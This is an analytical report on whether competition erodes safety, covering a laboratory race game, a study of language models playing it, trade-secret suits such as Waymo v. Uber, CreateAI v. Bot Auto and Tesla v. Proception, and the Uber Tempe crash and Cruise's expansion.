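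The effect of a player's position is also hard to separate from the player's character in this game. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who tend to choose Unsafe will tend to be ahead, which could hide a real calming effect of leading. Controlling for the first choice partly corrects for this and moves the estimate in the direction the experimenters expected. But a result that depends on the right controls needs a new experiment that assigns leads at random.

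The estimated response to rivals is more robust, though it also weakens in the last row. Some pairs played Unsafe more than others throughout, and giving each pair its own baseline cuts the coefficient by more than half. This adjustment may remove some real influence, because two players who provoke each other from the start will have a high baseline. Nobody assigned the rival's moves at random either, so all of these results are associations. They also explain little of the variation in choices, including why a person chose Unsafe in one round and Safe in the next.

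In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) refitted the fourth version to the public data and got almost identical coefficients. This confirms the arithmetic but can't show whether another group of players would behave the same way. They also found that winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, as expected given that Unsafe moves are faster.

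A more basic limit is that the experiment had no group that developed the same technology without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. Some people might have chosen Unsafe even without a rival, because it also paid more in each round.

### Four strategies

After seeing the data, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model to explain the pattern. It includes the three strategies from *To regulate or not*, here called Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe (play Safe first, then copy the rival's previous move). It adds a fourth, Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which plays Unsafe first and then copies in the same way.

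A simulated player who earns f switches to the strategy of another player who earns g with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(g − f))). The larger β is, the more reliably players copy the better earner. Occasionally a player switches at random.

The table shows what the first-named strategy earns on average in a race of exactly nine rounds.

| Match | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against itself | 59 | 59 | 59 |
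| Always Unsafe against itself | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Conditionally Antisocial Safe against Always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always Unsafe against Conditionally Safe | 106.6 | 47.4 | 11.8 |
| Conditionally Safe against Always Unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

Unconditional safety cannot last because a rival that is Unsafe once and Safe from then on wins every race by half a step, at a risk of no more than 10% (third row). In the simulations, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe when the maximum risk is below about 20%, the antisocial copier between 20% and 60%, and Conditionally Safe above that.

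The last two rows help to explain the change at high risk, which has little to do with prudence. Against an Unsafe rival, a company playing Conditionally Safe chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on. It stays half a step behind, so it never faces the setback. When the maximum risk is 90%, it earns 16.6 by losing, while the winner averages 11.8.

The model fits the experiment only loosely. With strong imitation and few random switches, it predicts 99% Unsafe play at the lowest risk, 98% at the middle one and 2% at the highest. Participants played Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. The experimenters improve the fit by raising the rate of random switching, which moves every prediction towards the middle. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the model offers no independent support for the claim about falling behind.

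### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues ran the race with language models as the players. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both this study and the original, so it is not an independent check. The main comparison covers seven models, five of them from their makers' smaller and cheaper lines. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close at 54%, but the other models' rates were much lower or higher: 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for three Google Gemini models. The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The table compares the human rates at each risk level with those Pham and colleagues give for five of the models.

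| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme, with nearly every choice Unsafe at the lowest risk and almost none at the highest.

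People differed from one another far more than copies of one model did. A clustering program sorted the first five rounds of all the races into eleven typical patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three of them and all of Claude Opus 5's into two. An average rate close to the human one is therefore weak evidence that a model plays like a person. GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, hardly helped to predict the model's.

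Pham and colleagues gave some models a description of the company's executive, which ranged over six levels from very cautious to very bold. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Human players' attitudes to risk, measured before the race, had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear whether the models understood the race. The paper reports a detailed comprehension test for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is not among the seven. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly 17% of the time. Such a model may choose Unsafe in reaction to the word "unsafe" and the story around it, without weighing speed against risk.

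The paper's extension to three, four and five companies used only the two OpenAI models, in 180 races with 6,120 choices. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of companies. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model that predicts a steady rise, because each additional firm leads the others to put more into speed and less into safety.

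These races are a poor test of that prediction, since adding companies also changed the payments. If k of N companies are Safe, each Safe one earns 4 / (k + 1.5(N − k)) − 1 per round. Two Safe companies racing each other earn 1 unit each per round, as before, but five Safe companies each lose 0.2 units per round. There was no matching set of two-company races for comparison, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

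Position had no consistent effect here either. Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the executive was described as bold, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal occurs because a model that plays Unsafe often ends up in the lead, which is also a problem in the human data.

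### What carries over to fleet operators

The human experiment gives some reason to expect that one operator's shortcut makes a rival's more likely. It gives weaker reason to expect that followers are the ones who take risks, and the history of Tesla and Waymo is a better source of evidence on that. The language model results add little to either point, because they show how particular programs respond to particular prompts, and fleet operators don't use GPT-5-nano to set their launch dates.

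Even the first expectation depends on what rivals can see. Players learned after every round whether the other company had been Safe or Unsafe. A robotaxi operator usually can't see how much testing a rival has done, so it could mistake a well-prepared launch for a reckless one and cut its own testing in response. It also may not know whether its own plan is unsafe, whereas the players' choices were labeled.

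The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, and it isn't obvious which way this biases the result. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 49 studies and found no overall difference between the risks people take for themselves and for others. In *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others*, people chose a risky option 55% of the time when somebody else would bear the loss and 46% when they would bear it themselves, a difference that was barely significant. Neither result comes from a race, and losing someone else's money is very different from injuring a pedestrian.

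The experiment also had no customers or regulators. The players were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, which may matter more than the absence of victims. *Reputational concerns, not altruism, motivate restraint when gambling with other people's money* attributes people's caution in such cases to concern about how others see them. An operator whose robots crash can lose riders and its permit during the race, while the only penalty in the experiment came after the finish.

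The rule that losers face no setback is particularly unrealistic for cars on a street. A follower's cars can hit someone whether or not the company ever catches up. The game therefore gives a follower less reason to test carefully than it would have in reality, at least if the operator pays for its crashes.

Finally, the stakes were small. The prize was worth £2, and players could earn a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes of play. People deciding alone, with two minutes for each choice, may risk such sums more freely than a company would risk its operating permit. The experiment also had no equivalent of a company's engineers who can object to a launch, lawyers who can delay it, or any investors who want it sooner.

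## Waymo v. Uber and later suits over stolen designs

In the laboratory race, a company could catch up only by moving faster, but a real follower can also hire the leader's engineers, who sometimes bring the leader's files with them. In the United States, the leader's usual remedy is a lawsuit over trade secrets, meaning information that is commercially valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

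The best-documented suit of this kind is *Waymo v. Uber*, which concerned LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. Both companies wanted to build their own LiDAR because they expected it to outperform anything on sale. The fullest account is *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017), in which Judge William Alsup decided what Uber had to do before trial. He wrote it less than three months after Waymo sued, so his findings were provisional.

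### The files and the purchase of Otto

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo in December 2016. In the summer of 2015 he told a colleague that he wanted to start a self-driving car company and that Uber would be interested in buying the team behind Google's LiDAR. On December 11 that year he installed the software he needed to reach a password-protected store of design files and downloaded more than 14,000 of them to his work laptop, a total of 9.7 gigabytes, including 2 gigabytes from LiDAR folders. Three days later he connected a portable data device to the laptop for about eight hours, and four days after that he wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system.

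In January 2016 Levandowski exported six more documents to a personal device and told the same colleague that he planned to "replicate" the LiDAR at his new company. He founded that company, Ottomotto, on January 15 and resigned from Google without notice on January 27. Uber's executives had drawn up a list of milestones for the company before he founded it, and within two days of his resignation Uber was taking legal advice on buying it "in anticipation of litigation". In August, Uber bought Ottomotto and its sister company Otto Trucking, together known as Otto, for about $680 million and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving cars.

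Google became suspicious in the summer of 2016, when several employees left to join Anthony Levandowski. Around October, a Google security engineer discovered his downloads, ten months after he made them. Two further discoveries led to the lawsuit. In December a circuit-board supplier accidentally sent a Waymo employee an email about Otto and Uber, with drawings of a board that Waymo thought closely resembled its own. In February 2017 Waymo asked the Nevada authorities for Otto's filings, one of which described a custom-built LiDAR with 64 lasers. Waymo sued two weeks later.

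### What Uber knew

By March 2016 Uber had hired Stroz Friedberg, a digital forensics firm, to examine Levandowski's files and devices. Alsup concluded from this and from the early legal planning that Uber probably knew, or at least should have known, that Levandowski had kept Google's files. He reached that conclusion without the firm's report, which Uber claimed was privileged. Waymo received the report only in September 2017, after a federal appeals court rejected Levandowski's attempt to withhold it.

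Stroz Friedberg recorded in its report that Levandowski still had confidential Google material. He had also told Uber's leaders in March 2016 that he had found discs of Google data at his home, and he said he then had them destroyed. Uber therefore completed the purchase after a clear warning, but that doesn't establish that its engineers used the files.

Uber argued that searches of its servers had found none of the files and that its engineers had developed their LiDAR independently. Alsup pointed out that Levandowski could consult the files on his own devices without leaving a trace at Uber. He also noted that Uber's history of its LiDAR barely mentioned Levandowski, even though Uber had paid him so much to lead the work. Levandowski refused to answer most questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself.

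The US District Court for the Northern District of California postponed the trial twice as more material emerged, according to its *Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct* (2018). In September 2017 Uber disclosed about 15,000 emails and 85 gigabytes of other documents from Levandowski's time at Ottomotto. In November federal prosecutors told Alsup about Richard Jacobs, a former Uber employee who had accused the company of destroying evidence, hacking and corporate espionage. Alsup was willing to let the jury hear some of this but insisted that the trial was about eight alleged trade secrets, not Uber's corporate culture. He also warned Waymo not to treat every downloaded file as a trade secret.

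### What counts as a trade secret

California and federal law define a trade secret in essentially the same way. The information must be valuable because competitors don't generally know it, and its owner must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A company misappropriates a secret if it acquires, uses or discloses it while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means such as theft, bribery or a breach of confidence. It is legal to develop the same thing independently or to take a product apart to see how it works.

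Waymo easily met the second condition because it encrypted traffic to its file store and regularly audited who could use it. The dispute was over the first condition. Waymo initially claimed 121 secrets, and Alsup thought many of them were far too broad.

One claim concerned where the laser diodes sit on a circuit board. They can stick out, sit back or lie flush, and engineers know the advantages of each, so Alsup rejected Waymo's claim to a whole class of positions. Waymo then narrowed the claim to the exact measurement it had chosen after months of trial and error. Uber's LiDAR, called Fuji, used the same measurement. An Uber engineer explained that the number "was easy to type", which Alsup did not find credible. Alsup thought the measurement would probably qualify as a trade secret. He was also suspicious that Fuji and Waymo's LiDAR shared a particular arrangement of boards and diodes,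 because nobody had shown him another device that used it.

Another trade secret claim covered any circuit board with a certain pattern of spacing between its light sources. Alsup called this "Optics 101", because the required spacing follows from the way a lens projects light. Waymo's patent claims were no stronger. Its expert had predicted that Uber's LiDAR would send and receive light through a single lens, but the Fuji device didn't.

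To win an order before trial, Waymo had to raise "serious questions" about its claims, which is less than it would have had to prove to a jury, and show that it would likely suffer harm that money could not repair. Alsup ordered Uber to remove Levandowski from LiDAR work, to use all its authority to get the files back, and to let Waymo's lawyers and one expert inspect its LiDAR development. But he refused to stop that development, or even to ban the disputed measurement, because the hardship to Uber would have outweighed what Waymo had shown so far.

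### Settlement, plea and pardon

Uber settled with Waymo for $245 million in February 2018, before the fifth day of testimony, according to World IP Review's *Tesla settles Proception dispute as robotics tensions rise*. Uber paid in its own shares and agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. Uber's chief executive expressed regret but denied that the company had used Waymo's secrets.

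Alsup had also referred the case to federal prosecutors, and Orrick's *Roadblock in Place* (2017) lists the referral among several unusual turns. In August 2019 the prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one in March 2020, admitting that he had taken a document that tracked the progress of Google's project. Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison in August 2020. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving the sentence.

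The evidence for the main accusations is therefore uneven:

| Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Levandowski downloaded over 14,000 files | Alsup found the evidence compelling, and Uber did not deny it |
| Levandowski stole a trade secret | He admitted it for one document |
| Uber knew or should have known that he had the files | Provisional finding in 2017, no verdict |
| Uber's LiDAR used Waymo's secrets | Alsup found serious questions, Uber denied it, no verdict |
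| Uber destroyed evidence and spied on competitors | Allegations by Jacobs, no verdict |

The one secret Levandowski admitted stealing was a progress report, not a LiDAR design. The report wouldn't help anyone build a sensor, but it could show a trailing competitor how far ahead the leader was and which problems the leader had yet to solve.

### Why secrets leave with employees

Engineers can take an operator's designs more easily than an outsider could, because they need access to the files and know which ones matter. They are also free to leave. California refuses to enforce most noncompete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor, and in Texas ordinary employees may plan a competing business before they resign. An operator can still sue over what a departing engineer took. Foley's *A Roadmap For Litigating Trade Secret And Employee Mobility Lawsuits* says that suits over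 departing staff are rising sharply, partly because courts and governments dislike noncompete agreements.

These disputes are difficult because much of an engineer's value to a new employer is knowledge gained at the last job. Engineers may legally keep using their general skills and the principles of their field, but specific secrets remain with the former employer. Files are easier to police than memories because copying them leaves a record, and much of the evidence against Levandowski came from such records.

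Even those records can mislead. Sameer Kshirsagar, a manager at Google, exported five documents shortly before he left for Otto in July 2016. He swore that he exported them for his job at Google and took no copies with him. His offer letters from Otto and Uber forbade him to bring confidential information from other companies, but Uber produced no such letter for Levandowski.

### What a rival can learn by watching

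A competitor can learn some of a fleet's secrets by watching its machines work on the street. This table separates those secrets from the ones it could learn only from an insider or through its own research.

| Type of secret | Visible from outside | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor design | Where the sensors are, and often what type | Internal layout, exact measurements, calibration |
| Labelled data | Almost nothing | Recordings, the categories in use, the labels themselves |
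| Driving software | How the vehicle behaves in a given situation | Code, trained networks, results of failed tests |
| Fleet operations | Streets served, fares, waiting times | Costs, how often staff must help remotely, maintenance records |

Reverse engineering is easiest when the machine is for sale. A competitor can buy a legged robot and open it up, whereas Waymo doesn't sell its robotaxis. Armies can take apart the drones they capture, and some robots have security flaws that expose data without anyone opening the robot.

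The value a court gives a stolen secret also depends on what outsiders could have worked out. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year In Review* reports a 2025 decision in which the court measured a thief's head start from when someone could have reverse-engineered the secret, even if the thief did so later. The law firm also expects AI to make software easier to reverse-engineer, which could reduce how much information counts as secret.

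Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* describes a 2026 appeal that may also make such cases harder for owners to win. The judges ordered a new trial because the trial court had wrongly told the jury that the accused company must prove that the secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered.

### Tesla v. Proception

Tesla sued the robotics start-up Proception and its founder, a former Tesla engineer, in June 2025. Tesla alleged that he had worked on the hands of its humanoid robot, Optimus, and downloaded confidential files about them to his phones. He founded Proception within a week of leaving Tesla, according to the complaint, and about five months later the company announced hands that Tesla considered strikingly similar to its own.

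The two sides have since settled, World IP Review reported on July 1, 2026. No court decided whether the files contained trade secrets or whether Proception used them. The complaint alleged a download and argued that Proception could not have built its hands so quickly without help from Tesla's designs. In Texas, another company had to rely much more heavily on the argument about speed.

### CreateAI v. Bot Auto

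CreateAI, formerly called TuSimple, was an early leader in self-driving trucks and completed a driverless trip between freight depots in 2021. It dismissed its co-founder and chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, in October 2022. Hou founded a competitor, Bot Auto, in early 2023, and it completed a fully autonomous trip about 15 months after its launch, according to the National Law Review. CreateAI left the US trucking market around the same time to make AI-powered entertainment, then sued Bot Auto for damages and a temporary injunction.

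A Texas judge refused the injunction in late December 2024. When CreateAI appealed, its lawyer told the court that there was no "smoking gun" but "a mountain of circumstantial evidence", as Shrake (2025), in *Traveling Oral Arguments*, reported. The appeal court ruled against CreateAI on September 15, 2026. Its reasons differed for each claimed secret:

| Claimed secret | Why it failed |
|---|---|
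| Choice and position of sensors | CreateAI had shown both in a 2022 presentation to investors. Bot Auto also used different sensor models, positions and data processing. |
| Categories and rules for labelling driving data | The two companies trained their software in different ways, and Bot Auto had little use for CreateAI's rules. |
| Backup braking | Having a backup is a general engineering principle, and CreateAI had made public which braking system it used. |
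| Steering specifications | The two steering systems differed in several technical respects. |

The judges thought sensors mounted on the outside of a truck could be "no more secret than side-view mirrors". That reasoning applies to sensor positions that anyone can see or that the company has published. It wouldn't cover the internal design of a LiDAR, which Waymo and Uber fought over.

*What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) discusses the problem raised by the labelled data in detail. CreateAI used several convolutional neural networks, programs that recognise objects in images after people have labelled many examples for them. Its workers had to mark the objects and hazards in images from thousands of miles of driving. Bot Auto used a single transformer, a newer kind of network that can learn much more from unlabelled recordings. Both companies used certain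 "red" and "green" classes, but the court didn't accept this as evidence that Bot Auto had copied CreateAI's much larger system of categories. A secret that took years to build can thus lose much of its value without leaking, because competitors have found another way to solve the problem.

The court relied partly on Hou's own testimony that CreateAI's material was incompatible with his system. Hou had an obvious interest in saying so, but CreateAI had to show more than a reason for suspicion. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Homrig, LaHatte and Blacklaws, 2026) explains that a company can get an injunction in Texas by proving that a competitor has its information and is in a position to use it. Bot Auto argued in its *Brief of Appellee* (2025) that CreateAI had proved neither. By contrast, Waymo had download records for 14,000 files in its case against Uber.

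Bot Auto's speed alone couldn't prove that it had used TuSimple's secrets. Midpage's *CreateAI Holdings, Inc. F/K/A TuSimple Holdings, Inc. v. Bot Auto TX Inc*, a summary of the brief, cites a 2022 federal appeal decision that a company's commercial success is not enough to infer that it used a competitor's secrets. Bot Auto also gave a lawful explanation for its speed. It said it had started with newer AI, open-source tools and better sensors, none of which was available when TuSimple built its system, and its founder had already led one trucking company.

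CreateAI also failed to show irreparable harm, because its only remaining business in self-driving trucks was licensing its technology, and Bot Auto could pay it for any lost royalties. The appeal judges were reviewing a decision made early in the case on incomplete evidence, and they did not decide whether Bot Auto had stolen anything.

### Whether theft speeds up a race

Judge Alsup reasoned that if Uber used Waymo's secrets to develop LiDAR faster, the momentum would help it attract investors and engineers, and nobody could fully restore Waymo's position afterwards. Waymo said it had needed six months to work out the layout of its laser diodes and years to validate the design in production. A competitor that copied the layout might therefore save around six months on one component, but would still have to check that the component worked in its own device.

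No one knows whether Uber actually saved that time, because no one can observe how fast it would have progressed if Levandowski had left the files behind. Uber had abandoned Otto's first LiDAR project, Spider, in October 2016 without producing a working prototype, and turned to Fuji. A month after the settlement, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, which stopped its road testing. Levandowski's skills are an obvious alternative explanation for any speed Uber gained, since it paid $680 million for a seven-month-old company.

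Bot Auto's history also suggests that a follower can catch up quickly by hiring experienced people and using newer technology, so a narrowing gap between two operators is poor evidence of theft. Stolen designs may help less than their owners fear, particularly when the thief builds its system differently.

Faster followers would affect safety mainly through the leader's response. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader cuts its own safety when it sees the gap narrow. Waymo didn't know about the theft for the first ten months, so it could not have responded during that time. When it found out, it investigated and sued. Neither of Alsup's orders describes Waymo shortening its tests, though he had no reason to ask whether it had. Waymo v. Uber therefore supports the claim that racing companies take risks with the law, at least when the prize is large enough, but it doesn't show that theft made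 anyone's cars less safe.

### Whether secrecy holds back safety

The opposite worry is that operators withhold safety knowledge because they fear losing their secrets or being sued. The law gives them a reason to be careful about what they publish. CreateAI had publicly named the braking system it used, which counted against it when it claimed the system as a secret. Waymo persuaded Alsup that Uber might destroy Waymo's secrets by disclosing them in regulatory filings. Otto's filing in Nevada had already given Waymo technical details and evidence for a lawsuit, so an operator that describes its technology fully to a regulator may give a competitor both.

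The legal definition of a trade secret can also cover knowledge that would prevent accidents. Suppose an operator tests ten ways of detecting pedestrians at night, and nine fail. The list of failures has commercial value because a competitor would otherwise have to repeat the tests, and an engineer who takes it to a new employer risks a lawsuit. If the new employer, without the list, tries one of the nine failed methods on a public road, a pedestrian may be hurt. General principles remain free to use, however, so any truck maker can install backup brakes, whoever thought of them first.

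Lawyers say that companies use these suits as weapons. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies use them against competitors and former employees, in part because they have few other ways to protect their technology. A justified suit can still be aggressive, and Alsup accused Waymo of "gamesmanship" over its shifting claims in the same order in which he found compelling evidence that Levandowski had taken its files. Even an unsuccessful suit can be a burden. A list of cases kept by Stanford Law School includes a second suit by CreateAI against Bot Auto, this one over patents.

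Courts limit what companies can gain from trade-secret suits. Waymo initially claimed 121 secrets, but only eight remained by the trial, and Bot Auto was able to continue its work. Plaintiffs can also lose money. Foley, which represented the defendants, describes a Texas case in which a distributor of pumps and valves sued former employees and a competitor. The distributor ended up with a judgment of $33,500 for trade secrets, while the defendants won more than $2.3 million in legal fees. That large award depended on a separate claim for theft, which in Texas entitles the winner to its fees.

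None of this measures how much safety knowledge goes unshared. That would require comparing what engineers publish or tell regulators before and after a major suit, or between places with stricter and looser secrecy laws. Waymo has released labelled recordings from its cars for non-commercial research since 2019, but most of its rivals share little, even about their mileage.

Fear of exposing trade secrets is a weak explanation for the unpublished mileage. An operator can publish its miles and crashes without revealing where its diodes sit, how it labels its data or what its code contains. It might still worry that competitors would learn how much it is testing, or that customers would see a bad record. Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold detailed accounts of near misses, which can reveal what the software failed to recognise and how engineers fixed it. These accounts are also more useful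 to another operator trying to avoid the same mistake.

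## Two crashes that ended robotaxi programmes

One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, a month after the company settled with Waymo over the stolen files. Five and a half years later, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Both companies were competing with Waymo, and both later gave up developing robotaxis, so people often cite the crashes as examples of how racing against rivals harms safety. Internal records and employees' accounts support part of that claim for Uber, but the evidence for Cruise is weaker.

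### The last six seconds in Tempe

The fullest account of the first crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame.

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, well away from any crosswalk. A Volvo SUV with Uber's driving system was approaching her at 44 mph on a regular test route, with one safety driver behind the wheel. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when she was about 350 feet away. The table shows how the software classified her from then on.

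| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight ahead in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and straight ahead in the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight ahead in the next lane |
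| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever the type changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. If the type then stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects that were either standing still or heading up the road.

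The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have treated crossing the road as her likely goal, because she was away from a crosswalk, and it could have predicted her path only by tracking her consistently. Uber knew that people cross in the middle of the block and trained its safety drivers to watch for them. The drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

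### Why the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so, and only hard braking could have helped.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and let it build up only gradually. If avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking, the software delayed braking for one second, without warning the safety driver, so that it could check that the hazard was real or the driver could take over. If braking within the limits still could not prevent a collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

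Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The delay probably didn't cause Herzberg's death. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph, because the brakes would still have been building up force. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low 20s. The time the software lost in the preceding four seconds mattered more. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's earlier positions, the car recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds ahead and stopped in time.

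The Volvo also had factory emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its self-driving system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with the factory braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results may overstate how well the braking worked, since the simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo rated the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

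Uber had a technical reason for switching off Volvo's factory braking system. Its radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo which system should take priority, and by December 2018 both could run together. Uber could therefore have kept the factory braking on if it had chosen to spend the time and engineering effort earlier.

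### One safety driver instead of two

With so many automatic protections missing, Uber was relying on the person in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone. During the half hour that the car was moving on public roads, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, long enough to prevent the crash.

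Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a tablet and gave both jobs to the driver. A second person in the car could have seen Herzberg or told the driver to put the phone away.

People are poor at watching for rare failures, and get worse as the failures become rarer. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the driver had completed it 73 times herself. Supervisors could have checked on drivers through cameras inside the cars, but rarely did. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones and fired nine of them.

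The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety but had no experience managing it. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing causes. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

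### The pressure inside Uber

The NTSB did not list competition among the causes. The best evidence that it played a part comes from Business Insider, which interviewed seven current and former employees later in 2018 and read internal emails and meeting notes. The employees described pressure to catch up with competitors, but much of that pressure reached them through their own chief executive.

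Dara Khosrowshahi took over Uber in 2017. Its self-driving unit was spending at least $600 million a year and was far behind Waymo, and press reports suggested he should close it. The unit's leaders planned to impress him with a demonstration ride around April 2018. In November 2017 the product team asked engineers to limit the ride in a big demonstration to one "bad experience". Because the software was immature, the easiest way to make a ride smoother was to have the car react to fewer of the things it detected.

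Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard. They said that sudden maneuvers could themselves cause a crash and that a safety driver would already have reacted to a real threat. Some employees suspected a link to the ride, but the only other evidence for one is the timing. A few weeks later, the engineers restored some of the swerving, but not the hard braking.

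The evidence is stronger for Uber's decision to use one safety driver instead of two. Uber told the NTSB that the change allowed it to increase the number of test cars. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change helped Uber double the miles it could log with the same two people. Like other developers, Uber treated miles driven without human help as a sign of progress, and it later admitted that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". Some employees received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, though Uber says that these bonuses were few and that it has since abolished them.

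Uber's executives also had a warning from Robbie Miller, a manager of test operations, who emailed them five days before the crash (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). Miller wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February and that several safety drivers seemed poorly trained or vetted. The NTSB lists only 37 crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. But it counts only cars that were driving themselves, and Miller blamed some of the damage on the people operating the cars. His email is strong evidence that managers knew of problems, but the published extracts don't mention rivals.

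Some of Uber's leaders thought of self-driving as a race. In a 2016 text message that came out in the Waymo case, Anthony Levandowski told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, that second place was the "first loser". But Levandowski lost his position as head of the self-driving unit in April 2017, months before the decisions that mattered in Tempe.

Poor management also explains much of what went wrong. Employees told Business Insider that teams duplicated each other's work and that one team might not know that another had disabled a feature. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* attributes the car's failure to a series of poor design decisions. An operator without competitors could have made the same mistakes, and an impatient owner could have demanded the same demonstration. Competition made matters worse mainly because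 the unit was so far behind that its leaders feared for its survival.

### Cruise expands beside Waymo

Cruise was less clearly behind Waymo. Waymo had opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, but in June 2022 Cruise became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, though only at night and in part of the city. It then started services in Phoenix and Austin and prepared to enter other cities.

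On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, voted three to one to let both companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded dozens of cases of robotaxis getting in its crews' way. Cruise was then running about 100 cars in the city by day and 300 at night. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues operating permits, asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

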